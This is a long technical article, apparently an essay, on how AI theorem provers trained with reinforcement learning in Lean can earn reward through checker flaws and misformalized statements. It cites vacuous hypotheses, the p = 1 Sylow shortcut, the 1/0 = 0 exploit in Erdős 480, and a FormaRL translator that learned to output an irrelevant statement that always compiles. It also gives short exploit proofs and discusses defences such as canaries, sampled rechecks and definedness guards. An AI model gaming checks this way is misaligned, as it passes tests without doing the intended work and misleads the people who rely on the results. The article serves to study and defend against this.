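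Some of this pressure is useful, since proofs that check quickly take less compute to work with. But a limit measured in seconds also makes the reward depend on how busy the machine is, so the same proof can pass in one batch and fail in the next. A trainer can estimate how many valid proofs are lost this way by rerunning a sample of timed-out proofs with a much longer limit. Rejecting a valid proof is still less dangerous than accepting a cheat, because it wastes one attempt, while the model can learn to use the cheat on every theorem.

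### Should a flawed checker supply the reward?

Ten days after the DeepSeek paper came up on the Lean chat, GasStationManager questioned the usual practice of having the checker supply the reward. If the checker has a flaw, training pushes the model to exploit it, and nobody gets a warning when the model succeeds. Patching each flaw would lead to a constant arms race. He suggested designing the training pipeline on the assumption that the checker will sometimes be wrong.

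One of his ideas was to plant canaries, statements already known to be false, among the training problems. An accepted proof of one would show that the checker had failed. A trainer could also include a theorem and its negation and watch for proofs of both. AlphaProof already tried to prove and disprove its statements, so a similar system could add this check with almost no extra work.

Rute doubted that canaries would catch everything, because a model may not seriously attempt an obviously false statement. GasStationManager worried that if trainers discard every model that a canary catches, they may select models that avoid canaries and cheat elsewhere. This seems a good reason to use canaries as a signal to stop and repair the checker rather than as another penalty in the reward.

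His other idea was to have a second language model, without access to Lean, read accepted proofs and estimate how likely each was to be valid. Trainers would reward it for honest estimates. He tried a simple version with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, neither of which had been trained this way. Both noticed that the `apply?` line in DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof did not close its goal, though Thomas Zhu found that o3 also reported several errors that weren't there. Both rejected the valid proof about numbers with three divisors because they could not follow its chained tactics. They did better on a few other proofs. Such a model could select proofs for closer inspection, but these results give no reason to let it replace Lean as the source of the reward.

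Rute disagreed that checkers will always have exploitable bugs. He thought that a small, heavily inspected checker, supported by other kernels, would leave very little to attack. He proposed running a fast check inside the training loop and more rigorous checks periodically and on every published result. GasStationManager replied that some users will need to trust more than the kernel, for instance when they prove facts about programs and then run them. The kernel bugs of 2026 make Rute's position look somewhat optimistic, but his proposal is still the most practical one.

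Even a small sample can reveal a common cheat. Suppose the fast check accepts 2,000 proofs in an iteration, 5% of them are false, and comparator rechecks a random 1%. Those 20 proofs have a 64% chance of including at least one false one. After three such iterations the chance is about 95%, and the rechecks have taken a total of 20 minutes on one core. Sampling works less well against a rare cheat, and by the time it finds one, the model has already learned from it. A trainer who can run the strict check before every update should do so.

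### A bet on what comparator will miss

In September 2026 a formal-methods researcher and a programmer who reviews Lean metaprograms bet $256 on whether a flawed proof would get past both comparator and human experts. The researcher wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but has a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to find. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss the proof, and the flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

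The researcher's strongest argument is that companies have good reason to train models on theorem proving, and reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. He sees no reason for Lean to be an exception. He also thinks it's unclear whether OpenAI's models found all their kernel bugs when researchers asked them to look, or found some while trying to earn a reward. His experience in security makes him doubt that reviewers will spot every exploit, since code can look harmless and still do something else.

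The programmer expects more kernel bugs and more cheating too, but thinks experts would find the flaw in time. Any proof that passes comparator has to leave the sandbox as a text file that cannot run code. Experts can load that file into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways, and an exploit built to fool the kernel is unlikely to look normal in all of them. For example, the malformed declaration in the fake Collatz disproof fails as soon as someone writes it back as ordinary Lean code.

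He concedes that a small exploit could hide in an enormous proof, and that he has given little thought to mistakes in the trusted statement. Both concessions strengthen the researcher's case, since AI-generated proofs can be as long as Alpöge's and comparator can't detect a wrong statement. Still, 48 hours is a long time for a suspicious result to survive the scrutiny of many experts, so the programmer's side of the bet seems better for a famous theorem.

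His argument is much weaker for training. A proof of a famous conjecture attracts experts who can spend two days testing it, but nobody examines thousands of attempts per iteration that closely. A model could therefore be rewarded for weeks for exploiting a flaw that experts would find in an afternoon.

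## What goes wrong when the formal statement is not the intended one?

If the trainer's reference statement is wrong, comparator and every independent kernel will still accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Stricter proof checking cannot help, because the error is in the translation from ordinary language, not in the proof.

Famous conjectures are fairly safe from this mismatch because experts examine their formal versions, as they did for the Riemann Hypothesis. In the thread that Rute started on standards for Lean proofs, Timothy Chow contrasted such conjectures with an ordinary lemma in a preprint, where the average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean and printed versions match. The statements in a training set are more like that lemma, but there can be millions of them, and usually nobody reads them.

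### Weak, vacuous, false and different statements

A misformalized statement can be weaker than the intended one, vacuous, false, or a different theorem. Omitting a condition can cause several of these problems.

Consider a textbook exercise about groups with 312 elements. The task is to prove that such a group has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. A Sylow p-subgroup is a subgroup whose size is the largest power of p that divides the size of the group. Since 312 = 8 × 3 × 13, one can try p = 13. By a standard theorem, the number of Sylow 13-subgroups divides 24 and leaves remainder 1 on division by 13. Only 1 fits, and a Sylow subgroup with no rivals is always normal. The Lean version that Ammanamanchi and colleagues quote in their audit of benchmarks ends like this:

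`∃ (p : Nat) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal`

This statement does not require p to be prime or to divide 312. A prover can choose p = 1. The only candidate is then the one-element subgroup, which is normal in every group, so the statement is true but far too weak. Other weak statements omit part of the task. A 1983 IMO problem is to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds, but a widely used miniF2F version contains only the inequality.

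The next example comes from CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems. It concerns an infinite word W, written in two letters, that repeats with minimal period N. An early Lean version expressed "minimal" with this hypothesis:

`∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N'`

The hypothesis requires that no number below N be a period of W. But 0 is below N, and every word has period 0, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. No word can satisfy the hypothesis, so the statement is vacuously true. A proof can derive `False` in a few lines, and anything follows from that. The intended condition was 0 < N' < N, and the benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

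CombiBench also contained a false statement. In a 1991 olympiad problem, there are 997 points in a plane, and the midpoint of every pair is red. The task is to show that at least 1,991 points are red. The first Lean version did not require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one red point, so no sound prover can prove the statement. That version also counted the midpoint of each point with itself, which raises the true minimum for distinct points to 1,993. Fixing only the first error would therefore have left the problem slightly too easy.

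A formal statement can also be true and substantial but still not be the intended one. A 1962 olympiad problem in miniF2F is to bound x, given that √(√(3−x) − √(x+1)) is greater than 1/2. One Lean version leaves out the outer square root, which changes the answer from x < 1 − √127/32 (about 0.65) to x < 1 − √31/8 (about 0.30). Both versions require similar algebra. The audit criticises this Lean version for omitting a condition that its inequality already implies, but overlooks the missing square root.

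The effect of a missing condition depends on where it belongs in the statement. Omitting "distinct" makes the theorem about points cover more cases, some of which are false. Omitting "prime" gives the prover more numbers to choose from, which makes the task trivial. Omitting "0 <" makes the hypothesis impossible to satisfy, because it has to hold in too many cases. Dropping a hypothesis from a theorem normally makes the theorem stronger, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that missing hypotheses leave a statement weaker and easier to prove.

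A formal statement that differs from the intended one sometimes does no harm. One of the main examples in one paper is an exercise about linear maps whose Lean version omits the assumption that a vector space is finite-dimensional. The paper calls this assumption essential, but the result holds in every vector space, given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes.

### What the audit counted

The audit appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It covers miniF2F, CombiBench, DeepSeek's ProverBench, ProofNet (371 undergraduate textbook problems) and FormalMATH (5,560 problems from olympiad to undergraduate level). Including copies and revised editions, it covers 13 variants with 10,318 entries. The checks are Lean programs. One tries small values in search of a counterexample, and another tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. Others flag risky expressions, such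 as a division whose denominator might be zero, unless Lean can prove them safe.

The checks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 come with a mechanical certificate that the statement is faulty. Half of the 398 are the added axioms in ProverBench, and 79 are counterexamples.

Dividing either total by 10,318 does not give an error rate. miniF2F appears in seven of the variants, two of which contain the same Lean statements split up differently. A single statement can also trigger several findings. ProverBench, for example, has 370 findings for 325 problems. Most findings are warnings about conventions such as 1/0 = 0, and some of those are harmless. The checks also miss many errors of meaning. They cannot detect the missing equality case in the triangle problem, because the theorem is true and well-formed without it. The firmest figure for a single dataset is probably the 55 counterexamples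 in the full FormalMATH set. They suggest that at least 1% of its statements are false, assuming one counterexample per statement.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 unprovable statements from four datasets and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but solved three and two of the corrected versions. False statements therefore lower a score by adding impossible problems. Weak statements raise it, and the provers in the audit passed less often on ProofNet#, a human-corrected edition of ProofNet, once these had been repaired, although the paper gives no figures.

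### miniF2F after correction

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) reviewed miniF2F by hand in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* and found that the formal and informal statements disagreed for more than half of its 488 problems. They corrected over 300 Lean statements, including 16 that had been unprovable, and released the result as miniF2F-v2, which has two versions. In the simplified version, the formal and informal statements match and may include the answer. The competition version restores the original contest wording, so the prover may have to find the answer or pick it from several choices.

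The table shows results on the 244 test problems, with 32 attempts per problem. The last two columns cover problems that Ospanov and colleagues classed as excessively simplified or unprovable in the original.

| Prover | Original | v2, simplified | v2, competition | 45 excessively simplified problems, original → v2 simplified | 13 unprovable problems solved after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
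| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% | 21 → 10 | 4 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% | 33 → 13 | 4 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% | 33 → 24 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% | 37 → 27 | 5 |
| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% | 42 → 36 | 8 |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's results show how the errors partly cancel. Its score on the simplified version fell by 13 problems, from 179 to 166. It gained five problems that had been impossible, lost ten that had been excessively simplified, and lost seven from a group of 40 with milder simplifications. Together, these changes account for 12 of the 13-problem drop. The same kinds of change account for only two of Goedel-V2's 19-problem drop, so other corrections or chance must have mattered there.

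If 13 test problems are unprovable, no prover can legitimately score above 94.7% on the original test half. LongCat-Flash-Prover's 97.1% therefore presumably comes from an edition that corrects at least some of these problems. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, many papers do not specify which edition they used, which makes small differences between published scores hard to interpret.

Ospanov and colleagues also tested what happens when a system starts from the problem in ordinary words, as a contestant would. They paired Kimina's translation model with Goedel-V2. On the original test half, the pair scored 77.5% if every accepted proof counted, but 49.2% if proofs of excessively simplified problems earned nothing. On the simplified version of v2 the two figures were 74.2% and 69.7%. (The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, 40%, for the best strict result on the original.)

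The corrected benchmark may still contain errors. Its creators say they supply a formal proof for every problem, but the later audit certifies eight faults in each version, including three counterexamples. A false statement cannot have a valid proof, so either the creators or the audit must be wrong about the problems with counterexamples, unless the audit used a different release.

### Erdős problem 124

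In November 2025 Harmonic's Aristotle produced a short Lean proof of a version of Erdős problem 124, which had been open for about 30 years. The problem concerns which whole numbers are sums of distinct powers of several given bases. Mathematicians soon pointed out that this version was easier than the one Erdős and three co-authors posed in 1996. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalization that nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof.

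The evidence suggests that the mismatch came from the source text instead. Nguyễn (2025) started a thread on the Lean community's chat titled *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. In it, Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, wrote that Aristotle had proved a correct formalization of a problem Erdős asked in at least one source. Erdős had published the easier version alone in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997.

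Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis and that the problem therefore followed from a known result, Brown's criterion. The criterion applies to an increasing list of whole numbers that starts with 1. If each later number is at most one more than the sum of those before it, every positive whole number is a sum of distinct numbers from the list.

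Bloom was less certain that Erdős had made a slip. He thought Erdős might have known the easy argument and misstated the harder problem, but called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

The formalization therefore seems faithful to the 1997 text, and any slip was probably Erdős's own. A reviewer who compared the Lean code with that text would have found nothing wrong, and would have needed the 1996 paper to discover the harder problem. Other Erdős problems did have faulty Lean versions. In problem 480, for example, the formalizer wrote m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

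### How many training statements are wrong?

A few misformalized problems can distort a benchmark, but training sets are much larger and get less scrutiny. According to *Aristotle* (2025), Harmonic had too much training data to formalize by hand, so it built a system that translates statements, judges them using Lean's responses, and corrects them. Where the data included an informal proof, another judge filtered out formal proofs that did not seem to match it.

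*DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) gives the most direct estimate of an error rate, reporting that at least 20% of its machine-translated statements were incorrect even after quality filtering. Tests of translation models offer a rough comparison. Lean experts working with Ospanov and colleagues judged about 91% of the Kimina model's translations of the original miniF2F test problems correct, but only 75% for the competition version. For Herald, another translation model, they judged 63% correct on the original problems. Error rates in training sets may differ because trainers filter their translations, which should help, and because the models may have seen miniF2F problems before and could do worse on new ones.

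Better estimates are scarce partly because most researchers test only whether a translated statement compiles, as *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026) points out. An experiment in *FormaRL* (2025) shows that a model can pass this test without translating the problem. The researchers trained a translation model with reinforcement learning and removed the part of the reward that compared each translation with its problem. The model learned to write the same irrelevant statement every time, so all its outputs compiled but none matched the problem. In the paper's example, the theorem's name mentions functions with a constant real part, but its claim is `False`.

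Counting how many translations a prover can prove is not much better. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) translated about 10,000 problems with its own model and with Kimina's, then gave Kimina-Prover 16 attempts at each statement. The prover proved 4,940 of StepFun's statements and 4,549 of Kimina's. The paper treats the higher count as evidence for its model, but a translator that simplified its problems would also score well. The unproved statements could be false or merely difficult.

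### What a prover learns from faulty statements

Suppose the training set contains a vacuous statement and the model makes eight attempts at it. In six it tries to prove the intended theorem and fails, but in the other two it finds the contradiction in the hypotheses and passes. GRPO then makes the model more likely to look for contradictions and less likely to attempt the intended proof. Weak statements have a similar effect, because the model can pass almost immediately by choosing p = 1, while counting Sylow subgroups gives it many more chances to make a mistake.

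Rewarding a proof that exploits contradictory hypotheses is less dangerous than rewarding a proof of `False` that exploits a kernel bug. The contradiction belongs to one statement, so the same trick earns nothing when the hypotheses are consistent. Looking for contradictions is also a normal part of proving theorems. The most damaging flaws are probably those the model finds in only some attempts, because if a flaw is so obvious that every attempt exploits it, the model learns nothing from that group of attempts.

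False statements waste attempts, since none can pass. If a fifth of the 256 theorems in one of DeepSeek's training iterations were false, about 1,640 of the 8,192 attempts would be wasted. Trainers can avoid much of this by keeping only theorems that the starting model sometimes proves, as Xin and colleagues did. But this filter can increase the share of weak statements. Suppose 700 of 1,000 statements are faithful, 100 are weak or vacuous, and 200 are false. If the model proves 30% of the faithful statements and 80% of the weak or vacuous ones, the filter keeps 210 faithful statements and 80 weak or vacuous ones. The weak or vacuous share rises from 10% to about 28%. Also removing theorems the model always proves would catch some of the easiest of these, but not those whose flaw the model finds only sometimes.

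When a formal statement is false, a prover can avoid some wasted attempts by also trying to prove the negation, as AlphaProof did. *DeepSeek-Prover* describes searching for a proof of the statement and a proof of its negation in parallel. A quick disproof saves the model many hopeless attempts, and the developers trained it on both kinds of proof.

As written in the paper, the second search keeps the hypotheses and negates only the conclusion. For the 997 points, the model would have to prove that every arrangement has fewer than 1,991 red points. That is also false, so both searches would fail. Negating the whole statement is more useful here, because the model then needs only one counterexample, such as 997 copies of the same point.

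DeepSeek's form, which negates only the conclusion, is more useful for detecting vacuous statements. Contradictory hypotheses imply both the conclusion and its negation, so both searches can succeed, which reveals the fault. If the trainer negates the whole statement instead, only the original has a proof, and it looks like any other theorem. However, watching for proofs of both a theorem and its negation is a valid test for a broken checker only if the trainer negates the whole statement, since otherwise a vacuous statement would set off a false alarm.

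Neither form of negation exposes a weak statement, because a weak statement is true. Rewarding disproofs may also bias a model toward checking degenerate cases first, such as coinciding points or n = 0, because many bad translations fail only in those cases.

It is unknown how much wrong formal statements harm a trained prover. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains the same prover on a raw set of statements and on a corrected set of the same size, then compares the results on problems that people have checked. AlphaProof earned its olympiad result despite many wrong translations, so a strong prover can tolerate them, but it might have learned faster from correct ones. DeepSeek's figure of at least 20% does not separate false statements from weak and vacuous ones. Anyone training a prover needs that breakdown to know whether the errors mostly waste computation or mostly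 reward shortcuts.

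## Why do conventions such as 1/0 = 0 make theorems too easy?

A formal statement can match the original problem symbol for symbol and still mean something else. In Lean, 1/0 = 0, and 3 − 5 = 0 in the natural numbers. These results are called junk values, which a library assigns arbitrarily where ordinary mathematics leaves a function undefined. They can make a hard problem trivial or a true theorem false.

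### Why every function returns a value

Lean functions are total, so a function from real numbers to real numbers must return a real number for every input. Division has no natural value when the denominator is zero. One solution is to give division a third input, a proof that the denominator isn't zero. According to Paulson's *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* (2021), de Bruijn pioneered this in his system AUTOMATH. Mathlib instead sets 1/0 to 0 and puts the condition "c ≠ 0" in the theorems that need it.

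Proving at every division that the denominator is not zero takes a lot of work. In *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, a chat thread that Boldt (2025) started, Jireh Loreaux suggested trying to write 1/(2/3 + 4/5) with `divp`, a Mathlib operation that accepts only invertible denominators. The expression needs separate proofs that 3, 5 and 2/3 + 4/5 are not zero.

Junk values also remove conditions from theorems. Kevin Buzzard gave the standard example in *Opaque junk values for partial functions*, a thread that Voss (2023) started. The rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c needs no condition in Lean, because both sides are 0 when c is 0. Sébastien Gouëzel added that Mathlib's rule for changing variables in an integral doesn't require the function to be integrable, because both integrals are 0 when it isn't.

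One person there, Reid Barton, thought Mathlib's policy was wrong, though he didn't expect it to change. He argued that users nearly always need to know that an expression is well defined anyway, and that a proof supplied with the expression could help automation later.

| Operation | Example | Value in Lean | Condition for the usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by zero | 1/0 | 0 | denominator not 0 |
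| Subtraction of natural numbers | 8 − 20 | 0 | second number no larger than the first |
| Integer division | 10/4 | 2 | exact division |
| Square root of a negative real | √(−4) | 0 | input at least 0 |
| Logarithm of a negative real | log(−2) | log 2 | input above 0 |
| Derivative where none exists | absolute value, at 0 | 0 | function differentiable there |
| Sum of a divergent series | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 0 | series summable |
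| Integral of a non-integrable function | 1/x from 0 to 1 | 0 | function integrable |

Unlike the other rows, integer division involves nothing undefined. Lean uses the same symbol for real division and for integer division, which discards the remainder, so 1/2 is 0 for integers and one half for reals.

In Lean, log(−2) equals log 2. Joseph Myers explained in Voss's thread that several of Mathlib's real functions return the real part of the corresponding complex function, and the complex logarithm of −2 is log 2 + πi. Ammanamanchi and colleagues incorrectly give log x as 0 for every x ≤ 0.

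### Why Lean stays sound

Many joke proofs of 1 = 2 rely on dividing by zero. They start from 1 × 0 = 2 × 0 and cancel the zeros. That step fails in Lean, even with 1/0 set to 0, because the cancellation theorem requires a proof that the cancelled number isn't zero.

In June 2020 Buzzard asked in a chat thread whether Lean could have a "mathematician's division" that returned a special value called junk (Buzzard, 2020, *37*). A week later he published a FAQ, *Division by zero in type theory*, which has become the usual answer to newcomers alarmed by the convention. Wayne, in *divide by zero*, recommends it over his own earlier essay. The FAQ's main point is that Lean's division is a different function from the mathematician's. The two agree whenever the denominator is not zero. Lean's also returns a value when the denominator is zero, and defining such a function causes no contradiction.

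Paulson points out that if a theorem's statement doesn't mention division, the convention cannot affect what the theorem means, even if its proof divides by zero. So only the statement needs to be checked for junk values.

Such conventions can matter even for famous conjectures. James Hanson pointed out in Boldt's thread that the zeta function, which is undefined at 1 in ordinary mathematics, has a value there in Lean. That value is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. If it were 0, a careless formal version of the Riemann Hypothesis would be false, because 1 would count as a zero with the wrong real part. Mathlib's version explicitly excludes the point 1, although this is unnecessary because the value there is not 0.

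### Four faulty statements and their repairs

The first example asks for a natural number below 5 that leaves 0 when one subtracts 5 from it. No such number exists, since only 5 itself would work. Lean accepts this proof:

`theorem small : ∃ n : ℕ, n < 5 ∧ n - 5 = 0 := ⟨0, by decide⟩`

The proof offers n = 0, and `decide` computes that 0 < 5 and that 0 − 5 is 0. The numbers 1 to 4 would do equally well. The repair is to subtract in the integers, where 0 − 5 is −5:

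`∃ n : ℕ, n < 5 ∧ (n : ℤ) - 5 = 0`

This version is false, as it should be. The conversion to an integer has to come before the subtraction, because converting the result afterwards would only turn the natural number 0 into the integer 0.

Junk values can also make the formal version of a true statement false. A textbook may state that x/x = 1 and leave readers to exclude zero, but `∀ x : ℝ, x / x = 1` includes it. Lean defines 0/0 as 0, so the formal statement fails at x = 0 and no prover can earn a reward for it. The corrected statement is `∀ x : ℝ, x ≠ 0 → x / x = 1`.

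The third example is a competition problem from FormalMATH, one of the benchmarks in the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues. In a sequence of numbers a₁, a₂, …, the sum of a_d over all divisors d of n is 2ⁿ for every positive n. The task is to prove that n always divides aₙ. For n = 1, the condition gives a₁ = 2. For n = 2, it gives a₁ + a₂ = 4, so a₂ = 2. Similarly, a₃ = 6 and a₄ = 12.

A real proof needs an idea, such as showing that aₙ counts the strings of n zeros and ones that are not a shorter string repeated. Each such string has n different rotations, so the strings fall into groups of n, and n divides aₙ.

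The Lean version has this hypothesis, and its conclusion is `∀ n, n ∣ a n`:

`(ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n)`

Here n ranges over all natural numbers, including 0. Every positive number divides 0, but Mathlib's `divisors` has to return a finite set, and for 0 it returns the empty set. The sum over an empty set is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. At n = 0 the hypothesis therefore says that 0 = 1, and a model can prove the theorem without any number theory:

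`intro n; exact absurd (ha 0) (by simp)`

The audit notes that the statement fails to exclude 0, but the consequence is worse than an extra case, because the whole theorem becomes vacuous. The repair needs two guards, one in the hypothesis and one in the conclusion:

`(ha : ∀ n > 0, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) : ∀ n > 0, n ∣ a n`

With only the first guard, the statement would be false. Nothing would determine a₀, but the conclusion would still require 0 to divide it, which happens only if a₀ is 0.

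In another FormalMATH problem, truncated subtraction reverses the answer. M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive integers a and b. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also the number 1, so M is strictly contained in N. The formal version of this claim uses natural numbers, so Lean computes b² − 4b as 0 for b = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}. M still contains 2, so N is now strictly contained in M. One fix is to move the subtracted term to the other side and write `x + 4 * b = b^2 + 5`.

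### What the audit counted

About 70% of the audit's findings concern these conventions. The audit flagged 1,518 possible divisions by zero, 796 subtractions of natural numbers, 538 integer divisions, and 540 uses of functions such as square root and logarithm outside their usual domain. Nearly three quarters of them come from the full FormalMATH set, and many others come from overlapping copies of miniF2F.

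A flagged statement may still be correct. The checkers sometimes fail to prove that an expression is safe even though it is, for example when a variable's type already restricts it to positive reals. Even without a guard, the junk value may be harmless, as in (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, where both sides are 0 when c = 0.

The counts also leave out junk values that fit none of these categories, such as the divisors of 0. The audit's separate search for contradictory hypotheses could still catch the problem about 2ⁿ.

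### Isabelle, Rocq and other systems

Switching to another major proof assistant would not remove the problem, because Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light all take the inverse of the real number 0 to be 0. Arthan (2015), in *Adventures in Formalization 4*, says the main reason is to simplify decision procedures, which are programs that settle whole classes of statements automatically. He was correcting Dominic Mulligan, who had written that these systems leave division by zero undefined. If people who work on proof assistants can get the convention wrong, a translation model's training text probably contains the same mistake.

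Paulson explains that Isabelle instead gives a divergent sequence an unspecified limit, so a prover can't show that the limit equals 0. The limit is still a number, though, so facts that hold for every number hold for it. Two unspecified values can also be provably equal. For example, Isabelle can prove that the least even prime above 2 equals the least exponent at which Fermat's Last Theorem fails, because no natural number fits either description.

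Rocq's basic arithmetic resembles Lean's. In its library of rational numbers, the inverse of 0 is 0, as larsr demonstrates in one line in *coq qarith division by zero is zero why*. A reply in *Division and Mod by 0*, a thread on Rocq's forum, argues that a theorem about division that doesn't assume a nonzero denominator verifies more than the textbook version, because it also covers a denominator of zero. That is correct, but the extra case helps only if the theorem's author wanted it.

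Agda and PVS are stricter. Agda's division requires a proof that the denominator isn't zero, which Agda tries to infer, according to a message that Mario (2015) quotes. In the verification system PVS, division accepts only nonzero denominators, and stating a theorem creates side conditions that someone has to prove. The statement "x/x = 1 for every real x" would create the condition that every real number is nonzero. That condition is false, so the mistake would surface before any prover attempted the theorem.

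### Do trained provers exploit junk values?

The clearest case is Erdős problem 480, which asks whether every infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 has infinitely many pairs m, n for which |xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5·n). In the faulty Lean version mentioned earlier, the condition ruling out zero was on m instead of n, so a prover can choose n = 0. The left side is then |xₘ − xₘ| = 0, and the right side is 1/0, which Lean also evaluates to 0. The inequality therefore holds for every m, which gives infinitely many pairs. Baez reports that Harmonic's Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting the formalization error, presumably the proof above.

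Nobody appears to have counted how often trained provers do this, or shown that training makes it more common. There is reason to expect that it would, since trying 0 first carries over to other statements more easily than finding a contradiction in one statement's hypotheses. Mathlib uses the same conventions everywhere, and people repeatedly forget the same guard. A model rewarded for trying 0 on some statements could learn to try it on all of them.

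A trainer can't forbid proofs that use 1/0 = 0 without rejecting some legitimate ones. For example, a legitimate proof of (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c may treat c = 0 as a separate case and use the convention there. These conventions can also make models lose rewards. DeepSeek's false miniF2F proof contained the exponent 1/m, which Lean rounded down to 0, so the step the model needed was unprovable.

### Which remedy works best?

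Guards are the simplest remedy, but they have to go in the right place and take the right form. *Hints for challenge 7*, written for a set of Lean exercises, discusses a question that seems to ask for a rational number whose reciprocal is 0. Lean's answer is 0. Someone might try to repair the statement like this:

`∃ x : ℚ, x ≠ 0 → 1 / x = 0`

Adding the condition x ≠ 0 with an arrow, as in `∃ x : ℚ, x ≠ 0 → 1 / x = 0`, leaves the theorem trivial. At x = 0 the condition is false, and an implication with a false condition is true. A statement that some x exists needs "and" instead, so that the prover must also show x ≠ 0. The result, `∃ x : ℚ, x ≠ 0 ∧ 1 / x = 0`, is false. The arrow is correct for statements about every x.

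Changing the type to the integers fixes subtraction, and changing it to the rationals or reals fixes both subtraction and integer division, but 1/0 is still 0 in all of these types.

For derivatives and infinite sums, a relation is safer than a function because nobody has to remember to add a separate condition that the derivative or sum exists. In Mathlib, `deriv f x = 0` is true when f has no derivative at x, so it holds for the absolute value at 0. `HasDerivAt f 0 x` is false in that case because it requires f to have a derivative at x and that derivative to be 0.

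Voss proposed keeping total functions but hiding their junk values, so that nobody could prove what 1 − 2 equals. This would block the proof of `small` above. Gabriel Ebner objected that even a hidden value satisfies general facts, such as (a/b)² + 1 > 0, and that if all functions shared one hidden value, there would still be odd equalities between them. Mathlib would also lose some useful theorems. By the end of the discussion, Voss agreed that setting 1 − 2 to 0 was probably the best practical choice.

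Partial functions such as `divp` offer the strongest protection, but they would make Mathlib much harder to use. A training pipeline can get most of the benefit without changing Mathlib by requiring proofs of definedness only for the expressions in each problem's statement. The audit's checkers already attempt these proofs, and a trainer could set aside every statement for which they fail. That would reject some harmless statements, but a trainer with hundreds of thousands of machine translations can do without them. It would also have excluded the faulty version of Erdős 480, because a guard on m does not prove that n is nonzero.

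## How can one test whether a statement says what was meant?

Requiring proofs of definedness would catch the faulty version of Erdős 480, but not a missing word such as "prime". No program can compare a formal statement directly with its author's intention, so people use indirect tests. Some tests check for signs that a statement is broken, and others compare it with a second version of the problem.

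### Faults that Lean can confirm

If a statement is false, a proof of its negation settles the matter. One problem quoted by Ammanamanchi and colleagues asks for the smallest whole number n such that 1/2 < n/9. The answer is 5, and the Lean version claims:

`IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5`

Lean treats these as natural numbers, so 1/2 and 5/9 both round down to 0. The least number in the set is then 9, and 5 isn't in it. A prover can disprove the claim in a few lines.

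A search for counterexamples takes less computation because it needs no prover. Another problem defines P = t² − 12t + 180 for days t from 1 to 6 and asks when P is 160, which happens on day 2. In Lean's natural numbers, t² − 12t is 0 on all six days, so P is always 180, and trying t = 2 refutes the formal statement. The audit's program tries small cases, such as the integers from −10 to 10 and short lists. It is unlikely to refute the statement about 997 points in the plane, because a prover has to construct the case where they all coincide. Isabelle has two established tools for finding counterexamples. Quickcheck tries random values, and Nitpick uses a logic solver to look for a finite counterexample. Lean's richer types make such tools harder to build.

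To test for a vacuous statement, a program tries to derive `False` from the hypotheses alone. In one olympiad inequality, the numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ are arranged in a circle, so aₙ₊₁ means a₁. The Lean version puts all n + 1 numbers in strictly increasing order and also sets the last equal to the first, which is impossible for positive n. Simple tactics can find a contradiction such as x < 0 and x > 0, but one like that in the olympiad problem may need a trained prover. A trainer can also ask for an example that satisfies every hypothesis, and if Lean accepts one, the hypotheses are consistent.

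These tests can prove that a statement is faulty, but not that it is faithful. The theorem about groups of 312 elements passes all of them even though it allows p = 1, because it is true and its hypotheses are consistent. A very short proof of a supposedly hard problem is often the only mechanical clue that the statement is weak, as with Aristotle's proof of Erdős 480.

### Comparison with a reference statement

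If an expert has already formalized the problem, a program can try to prove that the new statement and the expert's are equivalent. An obvious version of this test fails because any two theorems are logically equivalent. Given the weak theorem about groups, a strong prover could prove the correct theorem from scratch and report that the weak one implies it.

BEq, a measure Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids this by restricting the tactics a program may use to derive each statement from the other. The correct theorem about groups yields the weak one immediately, since the same p works. The reverse derivation fails because the p from the weak theorem might be 1, and the permitted tactics are too limited to prove the correct theorem from scratch.

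The restriction also makes the test reject some good translations. An early formalization of a textbook exercise described a perfect set as a closed set equal to its set of cluster points, while a later one used Mathlib's definition, `Perfect`. Mathematicians treat the two as interchangeable, but Lean requires a proof that they are equivalent, and a restricted search may not find it. A measure like BEq is most useful for scoring translators on benchmarks, where reference formalizations already exist. It can't check a new training problem that nobody has formalized, and a mistake in the reference can make its result wrong.

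### Translating back and asking a judge

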